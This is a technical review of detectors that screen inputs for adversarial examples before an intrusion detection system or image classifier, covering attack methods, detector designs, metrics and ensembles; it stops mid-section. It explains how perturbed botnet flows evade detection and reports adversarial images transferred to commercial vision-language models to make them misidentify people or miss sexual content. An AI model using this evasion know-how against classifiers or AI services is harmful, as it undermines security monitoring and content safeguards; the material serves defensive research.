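# Screening inputs for adversarial examples before classification: detector ensembles, their cost and their weaknesses

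## What a screening stage is and what it is meant to stop

A screening stage, or screen, is a detector that inspects each input to a machine-learning classifier and rejects those that someone seems to have altered to cause a wrong answer. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In the best-known cases, a change too faint to notice makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph, for example by calling a panda a gibbon. Classifiers that detect malware, spam or network attacks have the same weakness. The classifier behind the screen is called the protected classifier.

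In network security the protected classifier is usually an intrusion detection system (IDS), which classifies network traffic as benign or malicious and raises alerts for human staff. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that the first generation of these systems read the contents of each packet, which takes a lot of computing and fails when the traffic is encrypted. Many newer systems instead read flows, which are summary records of individual network connections, with features such as duration, number of packets and bytes in each direction.

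### One flow, with and without a screen

Suppose an office computer infected with botnet software checks in with its command server. The check-in lasts 0.40 seconds and carries 800 bytes in 6 packets, and the IDS classifies it as malicious. The attacker then makes the bot pause briefly and pad its messages, so the flow lasts 0.475 seconds and carries 865 bytes. This lowers the rate from 2,000 to about 1,820 bytes per second, which can be enough to move the flow across the boundary the IDS learned in training. The IDS then raises no alert, but the bot still receives its orders.

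This flow is invented, but the size of the change comes from Debicha's doctoral thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, from the academic year 2022–2023. Debicha attacked three models with Zeus and Ares botnet traffic, and against one of them the average change was 0.075 seconds of duration, about 55 incoming bytes and about 10 outgoing bytes. The attack moves duration, packet count, incoming bytes and outgoing bytes towards their averages in benign traffic, trying 15 combinations of the four and taking larger steps each round. After every step it recomputes the features that depend on those four, such as bytes per second, and it stops when a detector that the attacker has trained classifies the flow as benign. The results call for some caution because the largest change to the packet count was 0.498, and a bot can't send a fraction of a packet. The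 experiment evidently edited numbers in flow records, which a working bot would have to round.

If a screen sits between the device that compiles the flow records and the IDS, the altered record reaches the screen first. The screen sorts records into altered and clean. Debicha trained the detector with both benign and unaltered malicious flows labelled as clean, so an unaltered attack should pass the screen and trigger the IDS behind it. The screen should stop the padded and delayed flow.

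Debicha ran this arrangement on traffic from the botnets Neris, Rbot, Virut, and Zeus and Ares. Without a screen, an IDS built on a neural network caught 24.8% of the altered flows on average. The screen flagged 93.4% of them, leaving about 7 in 100 for the IDS. The thesis also gives a detection rate of 96.9% for the IDS with the screen in place, but that rate covers only the traffic that reaches the IDS, not everything the two stop together, so the 93.4% is the safer figure to use.

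### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

Let $C$ be a classifier and $x$ an input with true label $y$ that $C$ classifies correctly. An altered input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x,\,x+\delta)\le\varepsilon,\qquad C(x+\delta)\ne y,\qquad \text{and the true label of } x+\delta \text{ is still } y.$$

$D$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ limits it. Three measures are common: $L_0$ counts the features that changed, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one feature. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$, so the middle condition becomes $C(x+\delta)=t$. With only two classes, benign and malicious, there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

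The condition that the true label stays the same rules out more small changes in network traffic than in images. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels change slightly, so a small $\varepsilon$ more or less guarantees that the condition holds. A small change to a flow record can describe a connection that cannot exist, such as one whose total byte count disagrees with its parts, or one in which the malware no longer works. Debicha therefore divides the features into those an attacker can set directly, those calculated from them, and those an attacker cannot change, such as the type of service.

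Four attack methods recur throughout the literature on screens:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), shifts every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the classifier's error $J$, giving $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y))$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
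- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form given in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), repeats that step several times and pulls the result back within the permitted distance after each one.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), estimates where the classifier's nearest decision boundary lies and moves the input just across it.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest successful change by minimising $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(x+\delta)$, where $\ell$ falls as the wrong label gains on the others and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

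These attacks differ a good deal in strength. In a comparison of targeted attacks on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that FGSM succeeded in 51% of average cases and the $L_\infty$ version of CW in all of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes CW as the attack that needs more computation and the stronger benchmark for a defence. FGSM alone is therefore an easy test for a screen.

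Even the weaker methods seriously impair an undefended IDS. *TAD* (2022), by Debicha and five colleagues, tested all four against neural-network systems. FGSM cut one system's F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alerts) from 98% to 48% on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, and PGD cut it from 83% to 38% on the older NSL-KDD. These attacks also changed feature values directly. The researchers capped the perturbation at 10% and did not change fields such as the protocol type, but they concede that the result may not resemble real adversarial traffic.

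### Two aims of defence

A defender can try to classify altered inputs correctly, which is called robust classification. The standard method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. The alternative is to screen inputs, which means detecting those that have been tampered with and rejecting them.

The case for detection begins with the claim, which *TAD* repeats from earlier work, that detecting an altered input is somewhat easier than classifying it correctly. One argument is that detection can't be much harder, because anyone with a good robust classifier can run it next to an ordinary one and flag every input on which the two disagree. This doesn't show that detection is easy, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks for each of the ten detection methods they examined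 and got past all of them.

The practical attraction is stronger, because a defender can add a screen to a system already in service without changing the classifier. Robust classification usually means changing how the model is trained, and retraining an IDS on adversarial examples can make it worse at its original job. Avoiding retraining matters most to an organisation that buys its IDS from a vendor. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such a customer typically sees only the alerts, not the model or its training data, so it can't retrain the model.

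Some screens need access to the model's internals even though they don't alter the model. The detectors in *TAD* start from copies of the IDS's own layers, whereas the botnet screen in Debicha's thesis needs only the flow features. A screen preserves the performance of the IDS itself, but if it wrongly rejects clean traffic, the combined system performs worse on clean traffic, regardless of how the IDS would have classified it.

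Rejection also suits some tasks better than others. In Debicha's experiments, every altered flow was originally malicious, so correctly flagging a flow as altered nearly settles whether it is malicious, which is what the IDS has to decide. Rejecting a tampered photograph leaves its true label unknown.

### What the attacker knows

A detection figure means little unless we know what the attacker knew. Security researchers distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows nothing of its internals, and grey-box attacks, which fall in between. These terms become ambiguous when a screen is added, because an attacker may know everything about the classifier but not know that the screen exists. Carlini and Wagner define their attackers by how much the attackers know about the detector, which is more useful here.

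| Attacker | Knows the classifier? | Knows the screen? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, outside | No; guesses some features | No | Debicha's botnet attacker |
| Unaware, inside | Yes | No | The attacker in *TAD*; Carlini and Wagner's "zero-knowledge" adversary |
| Adaptive, partial knowledge | Yes | Its type and training method, but not the trained detector | Carlini and Wagner's "limited-knowledge" adversary |
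| Adaptive, full knowledge | Yes | Yes, with its parameters | Carlini and Wagner's "perfect-knowledge" adversary |

Debicha's 93.4% belongs to the first row. It says how well the screen catches people who aren't trying to get past it.

How much an attacker can realistically know is open to dispute. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers will seldom obtain an IDS's model or training data, which are kept on some of the best-protected machines in a network. They say learning by trial and error is also hard, because alerts go to the administrator's console, not to the sender, and a burst of test traffic may itself set off an alarm. But Apruzzese and colleagues do expect an attacker to guess some of the features, since most systems use similar ones. They cite an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which an attacker with only this partial knowledge reduced detection from 99.9% to 70%.

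*TAD* uses a related argument to justify its choice of attacker. An IDS is probably a well-known kind of model, which the attacker can guess, but the defence is harder to guess because there is no consensus on how to defend an IDS. This argument is reasonable when the defence is rare, but it weakens as screens become common, and a defender who relies on it assumes that nobody will check for one.

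### Transfer

The attacker in the first row of the table is a threat only because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others. This is called transfer, and Carlini and Wagner note that it can happen even between models trained in completely different ways on completely different data. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and send the resulting examples to the real target.

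Debicha's botnet attacker does this. The attacker and the defender each trained a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, on separate halves of the same datasets and with different settings. For Zeus and Ares, flows altered to fool the attacker's neural network got past all three of the defender's models every time. Flows altered to fool the attacker's random forest succeeded less often, and the defender's neural network caught half of them. Transfer was even less consistent for Virut, where the defender's random forest caught 90% of the flows that had fooled the attacker's random forest. Averaged over all pairings, the defender's detection rate ranged from 8.1% for Rbot to 37.8% for Virut. These conditions somewhat favour the attacker, because an intruder listening on one infected machine is unlikely to collect a training set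 as good as half of the defender's dataset.

Adversarial images still transfer between models, even as models have grown. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD against publicly available image encoders and submitted the altered pictures to commercial systems that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify a person or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that images designed to make a model break its rules transfer unreliably, while images that make it misperceive the picture transfer well.

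### The four outcomes of screening

Every input is either altered or clean, and the screen either flags it or passes it.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Clean | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three measures follow from the counts:

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

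The detection rate, or recall, is the share of altered inputs that the screen flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are altered.

A detection rate has to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, since a screen that flags everything detects 100% of altered inputs. When Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR photographs, a detection rate of 70% came with a false-alarm rate of 40%, which they consider a failure in itself. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on how common altered inputs are. Given 1,000 altered and 1,000 clean inputs, a screen with those rates raises 700 correct alarms and 400 false ones, for a precision of 64%. Given 10 altered and 10,000 clean inputs, it raises 7 correct alarms and 4,000 false ones, for a precision below 0.2%. Even a screen with 97% detection and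 3% false alarms would have a precision of only about 3% on that second mixture.

Published results don't always use these definitions. Debicha uses "detection rate" both for the share of altered flows that the screen flags and for the share that the IDS classifies as malicious. *TAD* equates detection rate with recall, yet it reports 50% for a detector that passes almost everything as legitimate. Under the formula above, that detector would score close to zero. The 50% makes sense only as accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, on test sets that are half clean and half altered. A detector could get the same score on those sets by guessing.

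## Choosing a signal that separates manipulated inputs from clean ones

A screen computes a score that tends to be higher for altered inputs than for clean ones, and rejects an input when its score exceeds a threshold. Researchers have taken the score from five main sources: a classifier trained to recognise altered inputs, the input's distance from normal data, disagreement between outputs, reconstruction error, and earlier queries. Each source depends on a different assumption about adversarial examples. The choice of source also determines whether the defender has to produce adversarial examples for training and how many extra times a model must run on every input.

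Many papers compare scores by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Classifiers trained on altered inputs

The most direct method is to run some attacks, label the results as altered, and train a second classifier to tell them from clean inputs. This classifier can use the input itself, as Debicha's botnet screen does, or the protected classifier's activations, the values a neural network computes between its input and its output. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein, Fischer and Bischoff attached a small detector network to an inner layer of an image classifier and trained the detector while the classifier stayed fixed.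 Such a detector adds little computation because the classifier computes its activations anyway.

The method relies on future attacks leaving the same traces as those in the training set. A detector that reads activations also depends on one particular classifier. If the defender replaces that classifier, the number and meaning of the activations change, and the old detector no longer works.

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to transfer a detector to a new classifier. Their detector takes activations from four depths of an image classifier and condenses each set into a vector of 128 numbers. It links the four vectors into a separate graph for each image, with stronger links between vectors that point in more similar directions. It then mixes each vector with its neighbours in two rounds, and a small network turns the result into a probability that the image is adversarial.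 The detector is trained on clean images and versions of them altered by PGD.

When the classifier changes, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the graph stage and the final network frozen. They train only the part that condenses the new classifier's activations, along with a module that slightly corrects each new vector. The module computes this correction by comparing the new vector with the one the old classifier produces for the same image, so the old classifier must still run on every input.

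A detector transferred to a new classifier reached an AUC of 0.877, against 0.840 for one trained from scratch, averaged over three datasets, three changes of classifier and five amounts of training data. All the test attacks targeted both the detector and the classifier, so these figures are not comparable with results for attackers unaware of the detector. Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave an AUC of 0.299, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than altered ones. With only 1% of the new training data, the detector trained from scratch did better than the transferred one, at 0.789 against 0.764.

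It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the transferred knowledge. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the old classifier's vectors and kept everything else, the AUC fell to 0.819, below the detector trained from scratch. The benefit may come largely from running each image through a second network. A detector trained from scratch on both networks' activations would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

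### Distance from normal data

A defender can instead describe what clean data look like and flag whatever fits the description badly. Li, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Examples Detection With Bayesian Neural Network*, summarise three older detectors of this kind, all of which work on a network's activations. One estimates density, meaning how many training examples lie near the input. Another estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which reflects how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. The third fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one:

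$$M(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of activations, $\mu_c$ is its average over clean examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ term gives more weight to deviations from $\mu_c$ in directions where clean data vary little.

These scores need no extra run of the classifier, although density and neighbour methods must search stored examples. The description of normal data comes from clean examples alone. Some published detectors then use adversarial examples to set the rule for flagging an input based on its distances. Wang, Chen and colleagues object in *MANDA* that an earlier density-based detector needs many adversarial examples.

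Most such methods assume, as Li and colleagues state, that altered inputs lie off the data manifold, the comparatively thin region of the input space that real data occupy. MANDA, a detector for network traffic whose first version appeared in 2021, makes nearly the opposite assumption. An altered attack still has to work as an attack, so Wang and colleagues expect it to stay close to other malicious traffic even when the IDS classifies it as benign. The padded botnet flow described earlier would then lie close to other botnet flows, and MANDA would detect it from the mismatch between that position and the IDS's classification.

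To measure the mismatch, MANDA builds a second model that spreads known labels to nearby points and along connected clusters. This model gives probabilities $p$ for benign and malicious, the IDS gives its own probabilities $q$, and the first score is

$$s_1=\|p\|+\|q\|-\|p+q\|.$$

If the cluster model gives $p=(0.1,\,0.9)$ and the IDS gives $q=(0.9,\,0.1)$, the score is about 0.40. If both give the same probabilities, the score is zero.

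This score works poorly where benign and malicious clusters overlap, because an altered flow is then close to both. MANDA's second score relies on the fact that attackers usually make the smallest change that succeeds, which leaves the flow just across the IDS's decision boundary. MANDA adds random noise to the flow $N$ times, runs the IDS on each noisy copy $x_i$, and computes

$$s_2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|F(x_i)\|-\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F(x_i)\Big\|,$$

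where $F$ gives the IDS's output probabilities. The score is near zero when the outputs hardly change and rises when they swing between classes. Each noisy copy costs one more run of the IDS. An unaltered flow near the boundary also scores high, but Wang and colleagues argue that few correctly classified flows lie there.

Either score can work alone, with a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean inputs, so no adversarial examples are needed to set it. The full detector combines both scores using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the scores into a probability. Fitting those weights requires adversarial examples.

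Wang and colleagues restricted their attacks more than many studies of network traffic do. They left categorical features such as the protocol unchanged, kept numerical features in range, and adjusted correlated features together. On NSL-KDD, the CW attack reduced the accuracy of a small neural-network IDS from 90.6% to 34.5% when changes were limited to 10% of a feature's range, and to zero without limits. At a 5% false-alarm rate, MANDA detected 98.41% of successful CW examples on NSL-KDD and 98.50% on CICIDS2017. If all 483,355 flows in CICIDS2017's test portion were clean, that rate would produce about 24,000 false alarms.

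The assumption that altered attacks stay near other attacks is weaker for flow records than Wang and colleagues suggest. They argue that an input that has moved fully into the benign cluster would no longer be an attack. But a flow record contains only quantities such as duration and byte counts, so a bot's check-in can match an ordinary connection on every recorded feature and still deliver orders to the bot. MANDA's first score would show no mismatch in that case.

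### Disagreement between outputs

MANDA's noise test belongs to a larger group of methods that compare several outputs for what should be the same input. The best-known example for images is feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018. It assumes that the classifier's wrong answer depends on fine detail that a harmless simplification will destroy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image and keep its class probabilities.
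2. Make simplified copies. One copy might have fewer colour levels, and another might have each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbours.
3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones. This sum is the $L_1$ distance.
5. Take the largest sum as the score, and reject the image if the score exceeds the threshold.

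In symbols, with $f$ for the classifier's probabilities and $q_j$ for the $j$-th simplification, or squeezer,

$$s(x)=\max_j\|f(x)-f(q_j(x))\|_1.$$

The score ranges from 0, when squeezing leaves the class probabilities unchanged, to 2, when the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to one class before squeezing and to a different class afterward. Suppose the classifier gives an altered image of a panda probabilities of 0.90 for gibbon and 0.10 for panda, and smoothing the image changes them to 0.20 and 0.80. The score is $0.70+0.70=1.40$. A clean photograph whose probabilities move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.92 and 0.08 scores 0.06. The defender can set the threshold without adversarial examples by running the squeezers on clean images and choosing a value that only an acceptable share of them exceeds.

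Each squeezer adds one run of the classifier. The defender also needs a simplification that leaves the right answer unchanged, which is easier to find for photographs than for network traffic. Wang and colleagues say that image operations such as reducing colour depth either don't apply to traffic or don't work well on it.

#### Ensembles and random networks

Comparing several models is another option, but ordinarily trained models may all misclassify the same input, because adversarial examples transfer between them. To address this, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart's *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trained the members of an ensemble to classify ordinary data correctly while agreeing as little as possible on examples from outside the training data. Low agreement then indicates an altered input. The method assumes that real attacks will produce inputs on which the members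 have learned to disagree, and each additional member requires another full run.

Li and colleagues' detector, BATER, gets varied outputs from a single Bayesian neural network, which stores a probability distribution for each weight and draws new weights every time it runs. BATER runs the same image through the network several times and builds a histogram of the activations in selected layers. It measures how far these histograms are from those of training images in the predicted class, and a small classifier trained on clean and adversarial images uses the distances to label the image as clean or adversarial. Li and colleagues found that clean and adversarial images differed more visibly in this network than in one of the same design with fixed weights. They reported that BATER performed comparably to or better than other detectors of the time on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset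 of ImageNet.

The BATER paper also gives a theoretical reason for using random weights. If a linear approximation describes the network well near its average weights, random weights can't reduce the distance between the output distributions for clean and altered inputs. This result is limited, because the distance might stay the same, and a larger distance helps only if the outputs for clean inputs don't also spread out. BATER is also hard to add to an existing system because its random network is the classifier. An organisation with a conventional classifier would have to replace it or run a second network beside it.

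#### A verifier for a fixed classifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the protected classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The classifier $f$ predicts a class $\hat y(x)$, the verifier $g$ gives its own probability for that class, and the score is

$$A(x)=1-g_{\hat y(x)}(x).$$

A high score means the verifier assigns low confidence to the classifier's answer. The score is more informative than a check of whether the two networks choose the same class, because the verifier can choose the same class with low confidence.

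The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and would make the same mistakes without further training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore train it on adversarial examples chosen to be difficult. For an image with true class $y$ and a chosen wrong class $r$, they search within a small $L_\infty$ limit for an altered image $u$ that minimises

$$\ell(f(u),r)-\ell(g(u),y)+0.05\,G(u,r),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The first term makes the classifier predict the wrong class, and the second makes the verifier lose the true one. The third, $G$, penalises activations that look unlike those of genuine images in class $r$. To calculate it, Vashagh and Razavi-Far first build an activation signature for each class. A signature records typical values for up to 256 activations, chosen because they best separate genuine members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it.

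The verifier then learns to predict the true class of both these difficult images and clean ones, and to keep its probabilities on clean images close to the classifier's. As its weights change, the search produces new examples against the current version. The signatures are used only during training, and a deployed system runs each network once.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the 95th percentile of clean scores. On three image datasets, the verifier rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean images. The verifier is a worse classifier than the network it checks, with 85.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images against 93.4%, but the system still uses the original network's predictions. The published attack results all concern adaptive attackers. They cast doubt on the value of the signatures, because AUC was higher without them on both datasets where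 Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the two versions, although the verifier without signatures was less accurate on clean images. Training against the current verifier appears to matter much more than the signatures.

#### Response profiles

Vision-language models offer many outputs to compare. A CLIP-style model converts images and phrases into vectors and places an image near phrases that describe it. It can classify a photograph by finding the nearest of several phrases, such as "a photo of a ship". An attack needs to change only those few comparisons, but moving the image's vector also changes its similarity to unrelated phrases.

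Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure an image's similarity to 70 general phrases in seven categories, including animals, vehicles, food and scenes. They calculate 43 features from these similarities. Some describe how the response spreads over the categories, and others record whether related phrases get similar responses. Two use a Mahalanobis-type distance from the responses to clean images. Another two measure how much the response changes across three copies of the image with a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. A small network trained on clean and adversarial images turns the features into a score.

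The detector therefore combines three of the approaches above and needs four runs of the image encoder, one for the original and three for the copies. The copies improve detection considerably. In a test on CIFAR-10 with PGD, the category features alone detected 74.1% of altered images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding the two stability features raised this to 88.3%, and the full set reached 92.9%. The full set had an AUC of 0.987 in that test, but still missed about 7 in 100 altered images at that false-alarm rate.

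The attackers in the main tests had full knowledge of the vision-language model but did not take the detector into account. The AUCs for one model on CIFAR-10, in percent, were as follows.

| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on PGD only | Highest class probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.87 | Same detector | 89.95 |
| PGD-type attack with momentum | 98.58 | 95.07 | 92.59 |
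| CW | 99.59 | 90.35 | 70.39 |
| Attack that bends the image | 99.91 | 96.60 | 94.04 |
| AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks | 99.01 | 97.84 | 94.37 |

The gap between the first two columns of figures shows how much worse detection gets when the attack was absent from training. For CW, the chance that a clean image outranks an altered one rises from about 0.4% to nearly 10%. A defender seldom knows which attack is coming, so the second column is the better guide to performance in practice.

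The last column uses only the classifier's own confidence and needs no training or extra runs. On CIFAR-10 it is clearly worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in many more classes, it beat the 43-feature detector in 6 of 15 combinations of attack and model, even though the detector had trained on the attack in question. On STL-10, another photograph set, its AUC against CW was as low as 58%. Confidence is too unreliable to be the only signal, but it is so easy to compute that designers should check whether a more complicated score improves on it on their data.

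### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. One trained only on clean data rebuilds similar data well and unfamiliar data badly, so the difference between an input and its rebuilt version can serve as a detection score. Meng and Chen used this idea for images in *MagNet* (2017). It again assumes that altered inputs lie off the manifold of clean data.

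The simplest score is $\|x-\mathrm{AE}(x)\|$, where $\mathrm{AE}(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the input $x$. Computing it takes one run of the autoencoder. This score may miss a very small alteration, because the alteration may add less error than the autoencoder makes on clean inputs. MagNet can therefore also run the classifier on both $x$ and $\mathrm{AE}(x)$ and compare the output probabilities, much as feature squeezing does. This takes another classifier run and works if the reconstruction removes the alteration.

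With network traffic, the clean training data have to include unaltered attacks, as they did for Debicha's screen. Otherwise the autoencoder would reconstruct every attack badly, and the screen would reject them all as altered. The same applies to the distance methods. Even with the right training data, a screen can still mistake a new kind of unaltered attack for an altered one, because it also looks abnormal.

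### Query history

All of the scores so far apply to one input at a time. A detector can also keep a record of past inputs and look for the pattern left by a trial-and-error attack, in which an attacker who sees only a model's answers submits many slightly different versions of the same input to find a change that works. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, put the number of queries at 20,000 to 24,000 for one common attack on an undefended image classifier and 30,000 to 35,000 for another.

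Blacklight, a detector published by Li and colleagues in 2022, looks for this repetition. It divides each query into short windows and converts them into hashes, compact codes that match when the windows match. It then compares a random selection of these codes with those of earlier queries from all users, and flags a query with too many matches. Comparing across users matters because an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. But harmless queries can also resemble each other, as successive frames from a security camera do.

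Lee and colleagues add a second stage to deal with these false alarms. The first stage rounds pixel values to coarse steps, with a secret random offset and some random rounding, then looks for windows that match earlier queries and groups similar queries into sequences. Once a sequence has at least 15 queries, the second stage tracks how the probability of the class predicted for the first query changes across the sequence. During an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so this probability tends to drift. The detector applies the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, and flags the sequence if the $p$-value is below 0.025. The classifier has already produced these probabilities, so the method needs no extra model runs.

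The clearest test used sequences of 50 queries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences, which came from five attacks, and none of the 300 harmless sequences. Each harmless sequence consisted of random photographs, noisy copies of a single image, or successive camera frames. Blacklight with its recommended settings also flagged every attack sequence, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 97 of the 100 sequences of noisy copies and all 100 camera sequences.

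In another test, Lee and colleagues hid 50 attack queries among about 7,000 harmless ones. They report an average detection rate of 100% on both datasets, with false-positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. But they define the false-positive rate in two incompatible ways. If 6% is the share of harmless queries that were flagged, the detector raised about 420 false alarms and 50 correct ones; if it is the share of flagged queries that were harmless, there were only about 3 false alarms. On average, the detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, a tiny fraction of the queries an attack needs.

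Checking query history won't catch an attacker who prepares the adversarial example elsewhere, because a transferred example may arrive as a single query. It would therefore miss Debicha's botnet attacker. It suits online services that answer anyone who sends an input, since attackers can use those answers to build adversarial examples.

### Matching the signal to the setting

The best choice depends largely on how much of the model the defender can reach and whether attackers can see its answers.

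| Signal | Data needed | Extra runs for each input | Setting it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier on raw inputs or flow features | Clean and adversarial examples | One small detector | A closed IDS from a vendor, facing attacks the defender can imitate |
| Trained classifier on activations | Clean and adversarial examples | One small detector; also the old classifier if the defender transfers the detector | A model the defender controls and seldom replaces |
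| Distance from normal data | Clean examples, sometimes adversarial ones too | None, but some methods search stored data | A model with accessible activations and plenty of clean data |
| Mismatch between traffic clusters and the IDS's verdict | Labelled clean traffic | One run of the cluster model | Traffic in which attacks and benign flows form separate clusters |
| Change after noise or squeezing | Clean examples to set the threshold | One for each changed copy | Images, or other inputs that tolerate small edits, and a model that returns probabilities |
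| Ensemble or random network | Training data for new models; adversarial examples for some designs | One for each member or repeated pass | A new system whose designers can train several models or a random one |
| Verifier | Clean examples and adversarial ones made during training | One full-size network | A fixed classifier whose weights and training data are available |
| Vision-language response profile | Clean and adversarial images | Three more encoder runs if the service already uses the model, otherwise four | An image service built on a CLIP-type model |
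| Reconstruction error | Clean examples, including unaltered attacks for an IDS | One autoencoder, sometimes one more classifier run | Plenty of representative clean data and fairly large alterations |
| Query history | Stored queries, and sample attacks for tuning | None | An online service that answers repeated queries |

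## Building the screen from several detectors

Any one detector misses some altered inputs, and a designer can try to catch them by adding more detectors. Each detector in such a screen is called a sub-detector, and the formula that combines their scores into one decision is called the fusion rule. Suppose two sub-detectors each miss 10% of altered inputs, and the screen rejects an input if either flags it. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 1% of altered inputs. If they miss exactly the same inputs, the pair still misses 10%, and the second sub-detector adds only computing time and perhaps more false alarms.

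Two published designs for intrusion detection systems (IDSs) try to make sub-detectors differ by controlling the input to each one. *TAD* builds them from copies of the IDS's layers. *Adv-Bot* (2023) gives three small networks different groups of flow features. The detailed results below come from Debicha's thesis, which includes both papers as chapters. In both sets of tests, the attacker didn't know that a screen existed.

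### Copying layers from the IDS

*TAD* uses NSL-KDD, which describes each connection with 41 features, and CIC-IDS2017, which has about twice as many. The researchers drew more than 50,000 records from each, half normal traffic and half attacks, and ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW against the IDS. For each method, they built a dataset of all the original records, labelled clean, and an altered copy of each, labelled adversarial. A fifth dataset has the same clean half, but its altered half comes in equal parts from the four methods.

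The simpler of the paper's two intrusion detection systems (IDSs) is the "serial" one, a single neural network with three inner layers of 256 neurons each. It has three sub-detectors. One starts from the IDS's first layer, another from its first two, and the third from all three. Each adds two new layers and classifies the record as altered or unaltered.

Reusing what a network has learned for a related task is called transfer learning. The researchers compared three ways to do it:

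- Feature extraction freezes the layers taken from the IDS and trains only the new ones. Metzen and colleagues did this for images.
- Fine-tuning trains the IDS's own layers together with the new ones, which changes the IDS.
- Duplication with fine-tuning copies the layers first and trains the copies, so the IDS stays as it was.

They tried each method with four sizes of sub-detector on NSL-KDD records altered by FGSM, and averaged three repetitions.

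| Method | Average accuracy, lowest to highest across the four sizes | Effect on the IDS's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | 83.6% to 86.1% | None |
| Fine-tuning | 96.1% to 96.9% | Down by 0.6% to 4.8% |
| Duplication with fine-tuning | 96.8% to 97.3% | None |

As with the other detection figures from *TAD*, guessing would score 50%.

Retraining the borrowed layers instead of freezing them improved results by more than 10 points, while the size of the sub-detector hardly mattered. The researchers attribute the improvement to the similarity between detecting intrusions and detecting alterations, but that similarity should help frozen layers too. A more likely reason is that the IDS learned to keep only the information that separates attacks from normal traffic, and retraining can recover traces of alteration that it may have discarded. The comparison used only FGSM, the easiest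 of the four attacks to detect in these experiments, so the improvement against CW could be quite different.

The researchers chose duplication with fine-tuning for all later tests. It protects the IDS, but each sub-detector has to run its own copy of the borrowed layers.

### Sharing the input or dividing it

The serial sub-detectors all start from the complete record. For the other design, the "parallel" IDS, the researchers adapted Kitsune, an earlier system that groups correlated features and gives each group to a separate small network. A final network combines their outputs to classify the record as benign or malicious. The researchers used nine groups for NSL-KDD and five for CIC-IDS2017. Kitsune's sorting method left some features in groups by themselves, so the researchers moved these into the smaller groups.

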